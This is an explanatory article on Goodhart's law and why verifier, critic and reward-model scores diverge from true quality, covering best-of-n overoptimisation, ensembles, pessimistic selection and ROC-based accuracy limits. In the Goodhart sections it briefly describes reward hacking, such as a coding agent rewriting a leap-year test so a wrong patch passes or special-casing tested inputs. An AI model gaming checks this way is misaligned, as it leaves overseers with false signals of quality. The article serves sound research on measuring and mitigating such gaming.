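# Why verifier scores for AI outputs diverge from true quality

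## Verifier scores, true quality and Goodhart's law

In machine learning, a verifier scores or accepts an AI system's output in place of a direct check of its quality. It may be another model, a suite of automated tests or a simple rule. Developers use verifiers because direct checks are slow. A system can write a hundred candidate programs before an engineer has properly read a handful. Developers use the scores to choose among several attempts at a task, to report how well a system performs, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Every verifier has some error, which carries over into each of these uses. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, treats every verifier as a proxy whose error can't be reduced to zero.

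### One bug and several verifiers

Suppose a calendar program miscounts the days between two dates whenever the interval contains 29 February. A coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) receives the bug report and writes a patch. The patch is good if the program now counts correctly for every pair of dates and nothing else has broken. Nobody can look up whether a patch meets this standard, so we need a proxy for it.

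One verifier is the project's test suite, which runs the function on perhaps thirty pairs of dates and accepts the patch if all the results match the expected ones. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to read the patch and grade it in text. A critic is a model that developers train to predict, from the agent's record of work (the files it opened, the commands it ran, the edits it made), whether the work succeeded. Any verifier model, including a critic, is also a reward model when developers use its score as the reward in training or to rank outputs.

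Critics and reward models learn from labels, and researchers need labels to check them. A proxy label is a recorded fact that stands in for quality, such as "the tests passed" or "the maintainers merged the patch into the main code". A gold label is an experiment's best measure of true quality, and the experimenter hides it from the system being selected or trained. For the calendar bug, the gold label could be a comparison with a trusted date library over a million random pairs of dates.

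What counts as "gold" depends on the experiment, though. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) reports a coding experiment with verifiers of increasing strength. They range from one that accepts every program, through artificial ones that reject about 25, 50 or 75 percent of the wrong programs, to the public and private tests of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The public and private tests together are both the strongest verifier and the oracle that decides whether a program is correct, so a program counts as correct if neither set of tests catches its bugs.

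Verifiers accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss edge cases, while checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers. For example, a calendar patch that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year passes any test suite that has no interval spanning the end of February 1900. A correct patch may fail because it returns 31.0 where the checker expects 31.

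### Goodhart's law in its original setting

Goodhart's law, the usual name for what happens to a proxy under pressure, comes from monetary policy. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to target the stock of money to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it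 ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

The break was abrupt in Britain. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England research paper, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to autumn 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, eight times by more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for narrow money had only two misses of that size. An earlier Bank paper had concluded that equations of this type fitted past data well enough to be a useful guide for policy.

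Hacche's explanation was a banking reform of 1971. After it ended lending ceilings and the big banks' agreements on interest rates, the banks began to compete for large deposits, and interest-bearing money became more attractive to hold. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) starts from the same reform and the troubles that followed. The episode is good evidence that a well-fitted relationship can fail once the rules around it change, but weaker evidence that targeting alone caused the failure, because the reform changed so much else at the same time. A critic that developers fit to the patches of last year's agent and then use to train this year's is in much the same position as Hacche's equation in late 1971, because conditions have changed since it was fitted.

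### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy because of optimisation. In their notation, G(s) is the true value of a state s and M(s) is the metric. The decision-maker cannot see G, and keeps the states where M(s) ≥ c. For the coding agent, s is a patch, M is the verifier's score, and a higher threshold c makes selection stricter. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

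Regressional Goodhart requires only that the score be noisy, so that M = G + error. A patch with a very high score probably has both high quality and an error in its favor, so its quality is on average lower than its score. Among fifty patches for the calendar bug, the top-scored one probably owes part of its lead to a quirk of the critic. If quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of a patch's lead over the average score is error. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls this the most benign type, because the option with the highest score is still the best choice in expectation and only the estimate of its value is too high. A second proxy with an independent error can correct the estimate.

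That reassurance depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are more common than equally extreme values of the goal, and M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M. A critic that usually makes small errors but occasionally makes huge ones can then give its highest scores to the outputs it overrates most.

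Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a reward model trained on short patches may learn that more input checks mean better code, and then give its highest score to a patch with four hundred of them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a mathematical example in which the proxy and the goal are positively correlated normal variables, but every point outside a large circle around the average is discarded. Suppose we draw n points and keep the one with the largest proxy value. At first, increasing n finds points that are better on both counts. With enough draws, however, the chosen point lies close to the edge of the circle where the proxy is largest, and there the goal has only its average value. So as n grows, true quality rises and later falls, while the proxy keeps rising.

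Researchers call this effect overoptimisation, which means selecting or training so hard on a proxy score that true quality levels off or falls. They have measured it with learned reward models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the extremal form of Goodhart's law does not affect typical outputs, and that its onset is sharp and hard to foresee. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a rising proxy score as a hypothesis that quality is improving, and advises teams to keep comparing the score with independent quality labels on a fixed sample of tasks.

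In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, careful engineers tend to add tests along with their fixes, so an agent told to add tests can earn a higher score for a patch that still miscounts February. Writers disagree about whether the term also covers selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies it to selection too. If informative answers happen to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant's post reserves the term for interventions and says the effect disappears when one only samples and chooses. A system that only picks among finished patches is therefore immune under Garrabrant's definition but not under the wider one, though according to the 2022 paper the damage should look much like ordinary noise.

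Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. An agent rewarded whenever the test suite passes may rewrite the leap-year test so that it accepts the wrong count. Manheim and Garrabrant use "cobra effect" for the variant in which an incentive creates the problem, after the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. *Goodhart Taxonomy* presents the adversarial type as the main mechanism behind the original law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its own models as unlikely to be capable of such strategies and warns that its measured curves might not hold for models that are.

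In Goodhart's account, authorities that have set a target like to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation of the figures by others. A developer who publishes a verifier's scores as evidence of progress has a similar incentive.

### Five attempts, worked by hand

The simplest way to use a verifier for selection is best-of-n, which draws n attempts at a task and keeps the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling draws attempts one at a time and stops at the first one the verifier accepts. Both methods leave the agent unchanged. The baseline for both is pass@1, the share of tasks that a single attempt solves. The selection gain is the success rate of attempts the verifier picks minus that of attempts picked at random.

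Let the agent try the calendar bug five times. A critic scores the patches 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. By the gold label the patches at 0.8 and 0.6 are right and the other three are wrong. Best-of-5 keeps the patch at 0.9, which is wrong. A random pick would have been right 40 percent of the time, so the selection gain on this task is minus 40 percentage points. (Researchers average it over many tasks; a single task can only show how the sum works.)

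A threshold turns each score into a decision to accept or reject the output. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) builds its theory of imperfect verifiers on these two rates. For the five patches, the rates change with the threshold as follows:

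| Accept scores of at least | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Here the true positive rate stays at 0 until the false positive rate reaches 0.33, then rises to 1 and stays there, so the area under the curve (AUC) is 0.67. AUC also equals the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random incorrect one, so it can be calculated by counting pairs. The two correct patches, scored 0.8 and 0.6, and the three incorrect ones, scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, form six pairs. Both correct patches score higher than the incorrect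 ones at 0.4 and 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.9, so the correct patch scores higher in four of the six pairs, or 0.67.

Best-of-5 fails even though the verifier's AUC of 0.67 is better than chance (0.5). AUC gives equal weight to every pair of correct and incorrect patches, while best-of-n depends only on which patch scores highest. Submitting a random patch from those that score 0.6 or higher works better with the same scores, and is right two times in three.

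AUC can also overstate a verifier's usefulness when researchers compute it over attempts at all tasks together (pooled AUC) instead of among attempts at the same task (within-task AUC). Suppose an agent solves an easy task 80 percent of the time and a hard one 20 percent of the time, with equally many attempts at each. A critic that scores every attempt at the easy task 0.8 and every attempt at the hard one 0.2 has a pooled AUC of 0.80, counting ties as half. Its within-task AUC is 0.5, so it can't help choose among patches for the same task.

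That critic is also perfectly calibrated, so 80 percent of the attempts it scores at 0.8 succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a verifier's scores and the success rates of outputs with those scores. To compute it, one sorts outputs into bins by score and averages the gaps between each bin's mean score and success rate, weighted by the number of outputs in the bin. Splitting the five patches at 0.5 gives a gap of 0.10 in the upper bin and 0.30 in the lower, for an ECE of 0.18. Putting each patch in its own bin would give 0.42, so five attempts are far too few for a stable value.

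The overall bias is visible without binning the scores. The mean score is 0.58 and the success rate is 40 percent, so a team that reported the mean score as performance would overstate it by 18 percentage points. Multiplying every score by 0.69 would correct the average, but it wouldn't change the order of the patches, so the AUC would stay the same and the team would still pick the same wrong patch.

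Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* that better calibration improves selection. They report that their verifier raised best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 6 percent over strong baselines. The verifier scores each answer using information from all the other sampled answers, so it can change how the answers are ranked, which rescaling old scores cannot do.

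### Noise, gaming and the wrong label

A wrong patch at 0.9 can have quite different causes, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

The score may be noisy. If the critic overrates one patch by mistake, selecting for high scores can favor that patch because of the error. Comparing scores with gold labels on ordinary outputs measures the noise, and adding a second verifier with independent errors reduces it.

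The score may instead be gamed, meaning that the outputs have changed in response to the verifier. For example, training may favour patches that special-case the thirty tested pairs of dates. A check made before training reveals little about this, because it included no such patches. Someone therefore has to repeat the comparison on fresh outputs as training goes on. LLM judges can drift in a similar way and come to reward fluent accounts of failed work. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures this by the judge's false-pass rate. More training against the same verifier does not solve the problem. *Grounded Scaling* derives a lower bound on the loss that depends on the verifier's error, whatever the scale of training.

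Alternatively, the critic may have learned its label perfectly well, but the label is not the same as quality. If developers train it on merges, it learns to predict what maintainers merge, and maintainers can reject a sound patch because somebody else's arrived first. This gap can exist without any optimisation, so it is not a Goodhart effect, although selection can widen it. It is also the easiest of these faults to overlook, because the critic may reach an AUC near 1 on held-out patches that carry the same kind of label. Only comparing the label itself with a gold label would expose the problem.

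## Best-of-n selection against a learned reward model

Measuring how selection affects quality requires a gold label for every output that selection might return. Human labels soon become too expensive, because best-of-1,000 on 200 prompts involves 200,000 outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by replacing the human judges with a large model. Much of the later work on the subject copies their design.

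### The gold model and its proxies

The gold model, which served as the judge, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model generated pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers recorded which answer the gold model scored higher. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

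They then ran best-of-n on the proxy scores and looked up the gold scores of the selected answers. As n grew, the proxy score of these answers kept rising, but their gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, as did proxies trained on more data, once they had at least about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. One pass over four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but four passes over the same data did not change it.

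Using a stronger model to write the answers did not make the problem worse. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation.

Scores on individual prompts are much more erratic than the averages. One prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With 100 samples, it picked a remark about tornadoes (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). With 30,000 samples, it picked a description of potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

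### The distance measure and the fitted curve

Gao and colleagues needed a scale for how hard one is selecting, and they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For each answer, take the factor by which selection makes it more likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

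KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among ordinary answers, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n percentiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection makes an answer at percentile u more likely. The KL is the average logarithm of this factor over selected answers. It equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n for the highest of n draws. With natural logarithms, this gives about 1.8 nats for best-of-16, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000. The formula does not depend on the verifier, so a verifier that assigns random scores produces the same KL as a perfect one.

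With d for the square root of KL, the average gold score of the selected answers, measured from that of unselected ones, closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β) there. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score itself, which is a slip.) Beyond d = α/β the selected answers are worse than unselected ones.

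If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. Best-of-16 achieves a gain of 0.99. Best-of-60,000 is well past the peak but still achieves 1.16, because d grows so slowly with n. With values like these, choosing too large an n mainly wastes computation.

The researchers chose this formula using data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the fit at large n is a prediction. Both constants changed smoothly with proxy size, and β fell as proxies grew. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and needed far more KL for the same change in gold score, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

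### Gaussian noise

The simplest explanation for a gap between proxy and gold scores is noise, the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If the proxy score is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any selected advantage is error. Suppose both have mean 0. Among answers with a proxy score of c, quality and error have the same average by symmetry, and the two averages add up to c, so each is c/2. With unequal variances, the share of the advantage that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of both variances.

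Quality still rises with n. The best of 16 proxy scores is on average 2.50 above the mean, and 1.25 of that is quality. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. A judge without noise would have raised quality by 1.77 with 16 samples and 3.24 with 1,000, so the noise removes 29 percent of the possible gain at every n.

This model accounts for the term αd in the fitted curve, because the expected maximum of n normal variables grows roughly as √(2 log n), which is nearly proportional to d. Nothing in the model corresponds to −βd². Gao and colleagues concluded that a falling gold score must have another cause, which they expected to be mostly extremal Goodhart, where selection reaches answers unlike the proxy's training data.

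### Heavy-tailed error

Error with a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, can eliminate the gain from selection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the average quality of outputs with proxy scores above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average falls back to that of an output picked at random. If instead the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound.

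If a score is the sum of quality and error, and both are standard normal, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from 5 of each than from a quality of 0 and an error of 10 (the joint density is e²⁵ times higher). A very high score is therefore evidence of high quality. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, a very high score most likely comes from an enormous error on an output of ordinary quality.

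A hypothetical example shows how rare, large verifier errors affect best-of-n. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the verifier scores it exactly, except that on one output in 1,000 it adds a bonus of at least 10 that varies enormously in size. Whenever the sample contains such outputs, best-of-n selects one of them, and its quality is about average. The selected output's expected quality is 1.74 at n = 16 and 2.27 at n = 100, but falls to 1.19 at n = 1,000 and almost zero at n = 10,000. A check of 200 random outputs against gold labels has an 82 percent chance of finding no errors.

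So the rise and fall of the gold score doesn't by itself prove that the proxy is scoring outputs unlike its training data, but two pieces of evidence favor that explanation over heavy tails. First, Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models. The scores of Starling 7B-alpha were approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the ones they found were so improbable that using them 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and two models are a small sample.

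The second is that independent error, however heavy its tail, can't make selection worse than a random pick, because for any given error a better answer is still more likely to win than a worse one. But selection sometimes does worse than a random pick, as in one of the experiments described below. In those cases the errors must depend on the answer's quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice.

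### Ensembles of reward models

If one proxy overrates an answer by accident, another may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the proxies' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The gold model was a public reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers repeated the experiments with a quarter of the training labels reversed.

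All three ensembles finished as much as about 30 percent above the average single proxy with correct labels, and about 75 percent above it with noisy labels. Under the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules, the gold score did not decline up to n = 12,500, the largest value tested, but under the mean it did decline when labels were noisy. The mean offers little protection because one badly inflated score can still raise it. These gains are measured at the largest n, so wherever the single proxies had already passed their peak, part of the gain comes from avoiding a decline that a smaller n would also have avoided.

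An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that persisted for this reason. Their ensembles did better when the members had separate pretraining, the initial stage of training on general text, than when only the later fine-tuning differed. The five proxies of Coste and colleagues differed only in fine-tuning, so their errors probably overlapped more than those of separately pretrained models would have. The flat curve up to n = 12,500 is therefore weak evidence that there would be no downturn at larger n or with a different gold judge.

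### Pessimistic and hedged selection

Another remedy keeps the single proxy and changes the selection rule. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) derived an upper bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good reference policy. One term of the bound shrinks as n grows, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other term grows as √n·ε, where ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers. It grows because best-of-n can make any given answer up to n times as likely, and can therefore multiply the mean squared error by up to n. For ε = 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, this term is 0.08 at n = 16 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, up to a constant factor. The researchers also constructed worst cases in which the loss does grow at this rate, but an actual reward model may do much better.

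Their alternative applies pessimism, which means giving high scores less weight where the proxy may be wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-n. The algorithm draws n answers and computes a cut-off from their scores. It then accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off, and returns the first one accepted. The cut-off also depends on a parameter β (unrelated to the β of the fitted curve), and a larger β makes selection more cautious. For any fixed β, the researchers proved a lower bound on performance that holds however large n becomes.

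Of the five calendar patches from the previous section, only the second- and third-ranked were correct. With β = 0.22, the cut-off is 0.4. Only the top three patches, scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, are above it, and the rule picks them with probabilities in the ratio 5 : 4 : 2. It therefore returns a correct patch 55 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a random pick. Best-of-5 never returns a correct patch here, because it always picks the top-ranked one.

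Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on problems with known answers, including GSM8K, a set of elementary-school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy with four reward models at n = 8,192, relative to a single answer from the language model Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 0.87 ± 0.94 |
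| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 5.61 ± 0.92 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 12.03 ± 0.90 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.12 ± 0.96 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than no selection, but it only brought accuracy back to roughly the baseline. Switching to a better reward model improved accuracy far more. With the two largest reward models, pessimism and best-of-n performed about equally. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best value of β but did not tune n.

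*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposed ways to hedge against reward hacking. One method, soft best-of-n, picks each answer with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the calendar patches, λ = 2.5 picks a correct patch 46 percent of the time. Another method draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. The HedgeTune algorithm then finds the setting at which true quality stops rising.

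In an artificial test, the proxy was accurate except on the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers, where its scores fell as true quality rose. From about n = 50, well-tuned soft selection achieved a 10 percent higher true reward than best-of-n. With trained proxies of 44 million parameters, the tuned methods reached the peak in true reward and avoided the decline after it. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

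HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality, as a function of n, either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. For example, if average quality at score percentile u is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, expected quality under best-of-n rises to 0.55 at n = 4, drops to 0.45 at n = 30 and is back up to 0.58 at n = 100. The theorem does hold when quality has a single peak as a function of the score. A more important limitation is practical, because HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of answers, and a team that has them can also plot quality against n and pick the n where quality is highest.

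### Reproductions on other models

Several groups have reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with the open Pythia models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it under reinforcement learning, with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, had a similar error, so the data are not enough to choose between the two curves.

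The most recent test is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and sampled up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. They fitted the highest gold score reached against the number of comparisons M, but did not fit the gold score against d, so their experiment extends the 2022 work to newer models without testing its best-of-n formula on them.

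The peak grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2 percent of the variance and log M explained 99.0 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Returns diminish steeply under either logarithmic form. For example, √(log M) rises by only 40 percent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers' theoretical model offers an explanation, because its upper bound on the gain is proportional to the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL used in selection and roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the KL exceeds the second quantity, harder selection has no more information to use. By this reasoning, a team that wants to select from a much larger sample needs to collect more comparisons first.

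### The gold judge as a model

The gold score in nearly all of these experiments is the output of a reward model or another language model, so it can also be wrong. In the riddle example, the 2022 gold model rated the answer about potholes above "A sponge". Gao and colleagues said the main limitation of their work is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. Their proxies and gold model also shared the GPT-3 architecture. If both overrate long, fluent answers, for example, the shared error counts as quality, and the measured decline is smaller than a careful human reader would find.

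On GSM8K, accuracy with the OASST reward model rose with n and then fell, as the gold score had in 2022. This is the best evidence that the decline isn't an artefact of using a model as judge, because the gold label for GSM8K is whether the answer is correct.

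## How a verifier's error rates limit best-of-n

An answer to a GSM8K problem is either right or wrong, so a verifier can err only by accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out exactly how these two error rates limit the accuracy of the selected answer on a single question. That accuracy depends on the model only through the share of its answers that are correct, and on the verifier only through its ROC curve, which shows how one error rate changes with the other.

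### The accuracy of accepted answers

Rejection sampling is simpler to analyse than best-of-n. Let p be the share of the model's answers to the question that are correct, and let T and F be the verifier's true and false positive rates at its acceptance threshold. A fresh answer is correct and accepted with probability Tp, and wrong and accepted with probability F(1 − p). The method returns the first accepted answer, so

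accuracy = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

Suppose a verifier accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. On a question the model gets right half the time, 95 percent of accepted answers are correct. This share falls on harder questions, even though the verifier's error rates stay the same, because more of the answers it checks are wrong. It is 83 percent when the model is right 20 percent of the time, and 50 percent when the model is right 5 percent of the time. In the last case, 1,000 answers contain 50 correct ones and 950 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts an average of 47.5 of each.

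The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T/F, which is 19 here, so odds of 1 to 19 become even. Reaching 95 percent accuracy at p = 0.05 would take a ratio of 361, or a false positive rate of about 0.26 percent if T stays at 0.95.

The expected number of draws is 1/(Tp + F(1 − p)), or about 2, 4.3 and 10.5 for the three values of p. If a stricter threshold halves both T and F, the number of draws doubles and the accuracy stays the same.

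*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* analyses the same method under the name "accept-if-correct" and expresses its shortfall in terms of T − F, known as Youden's index. The two expressions agree when nothing restricts how far selection may depart from the model's usual answers. Youden's index alone is a poor guide to accuracy. A verifier with T = 0.95 and F = 0.05 and one with T = 0.90 and F = 0 both have an index of 0.90. At p = 0.05, the first gives 50 percent accuracy, while the second gives 100 percent because it never accepts a wrong answer.

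### The slope limit

A stricter threshold lowers T and F together, and the operating point slides down the ROC curve towards the origin. The ratio T/F is the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point. As F approaches zero, the line turns into the tangent, so T/F approaches s, the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. Accuracy therefore approaches

sp / (sp + 1 − p)

At p = 0.2 the limit is 33 percent for s = 2, 71 percent for s = 10 and 96 percent for s = 100. More computation can't raise it, because correct and wrong answers occur in a fixed proportion among the verifier's highest scores. A verifier avoids this limit only if it scores some correct answers above every wrong one. Its ROC curve then starts at a height T(0) above the origin, and a threshold that excludes every wrong answer gives 100 percent accuracy after an average of 1/(pT(0)) draws.

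Best-of-n has no fixed threshold, so its accuracy depends on the whole curve. Let ψ(F) be the probability that a fresh answer scores below the threshold whose false positive rate is F:

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

Dorner and colleagues proved that, for n of at least 2,

accuracy of best-of-n = 1 − (1 − p) · n · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF

The term after the minus sign is the chance that a wrong answer wins. It includes the factor n because any of the n answers could win, and the factor 1 − p because each is wrong with that probability. F is the share of wrong answers that score higher than a given wrong answer, and it is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The given wrong answer wins if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which happens with probability ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹. With a perfect verifier, T is always 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of the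 n answers is correct.

When n is large, a wrong answer needs a very high score to beat all the others, so only values of F around 1/n or smaller contribute much to the integral. There T(F) is about sF, and ψ(F) is about 1 − (1 − p + sp)F. The integral is roughly 1/(n(1 − p + sp)), the factor n cancels, and the chance of a wrong winner tends to (1 − p)/(1 − p + sp). Subtracting this from 1 gives the limiting accuracy, which is the same as for rejection sampling. The limits match because, with a large enough budget, both methods choose among the highest-scoring answers, where the ROC curve is nearly a straight line of slope s.

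The limit may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every accepted answer and a penalty for moving away from the original model. As the penalty weakens, the best possible trained model's distribution of answers approaches that of rejection sampling at the same threshold. This result describes the optimum for one question, which actual training may not reach.

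### Two verifiers with the same AUC

AUC averages over the whole ROC curve, while the limit depends on one end of it. Two verifiers on a question with p = 0.2 show how much this matters. The first, a recogniser, scores half of the correct answers above every wrong answer and can't distinguish the other half from wrong ones, so its ROC curve runs from (0, 0.5) straight to (1, 1). The second, a filter, scores half of the wrong answers below every correct answer and can't distinguish the rest from correct ones, so its curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.5, 1) to (1, 1). A test suite that passes every correct program and half of the wrong ones behaves like the filter.

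Both curves have an AUC of 0.75. The recogniser's accuracy tends to 100 percent, but the filter's curve has slope 2 at the origin, so its accuracy tends to only 33 percent. The formulas give these accuracies, in percent:

| Answers drawn (average for rejection sampling) | Best-of-n, recogniser | Best-of-n, filter | Rejection sampling, recogniser | Rejection sampling, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
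| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 28 | 28 | 29 | 33 |
| 4 | 42 | 32 | 47 | 33 |
| 8 | 62 | 33 | 82 | 33 |
| 16 | 84 | 33 | 100 | 33 |

(With the recogniser, rejection sampling reaches 100 percent at an average of ten draws and has no use for more.)

For best-of-2, the selection gain depends only on the AUC and p. It equals 2p(1 − p)(AUC − 0.5), which is 8 percentage points for both verifiers. At n = 4, the recogniser is 10 points ahead. Under rejection sampling, the filter leads at an average of two draws but falls behind above 2.5. A team that compared the verifiers at two draws would choose the filter and then stay at 33 percent however many more samples it drew.

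In every row, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-n. Dorner and colleagues proved that this holds, for the same average number of draws, whenever the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. Best-of-n in effect sets a random threshold, because the winner has to beat the best of the other n − 1 answers. On a concave curve, the extra wrong answers accepted when the threshold is low outweigh those rejected when it is high. In practice, though, best-of-n is easier to use, because the number of answers is fixed in advance and they can be generated in parallel.

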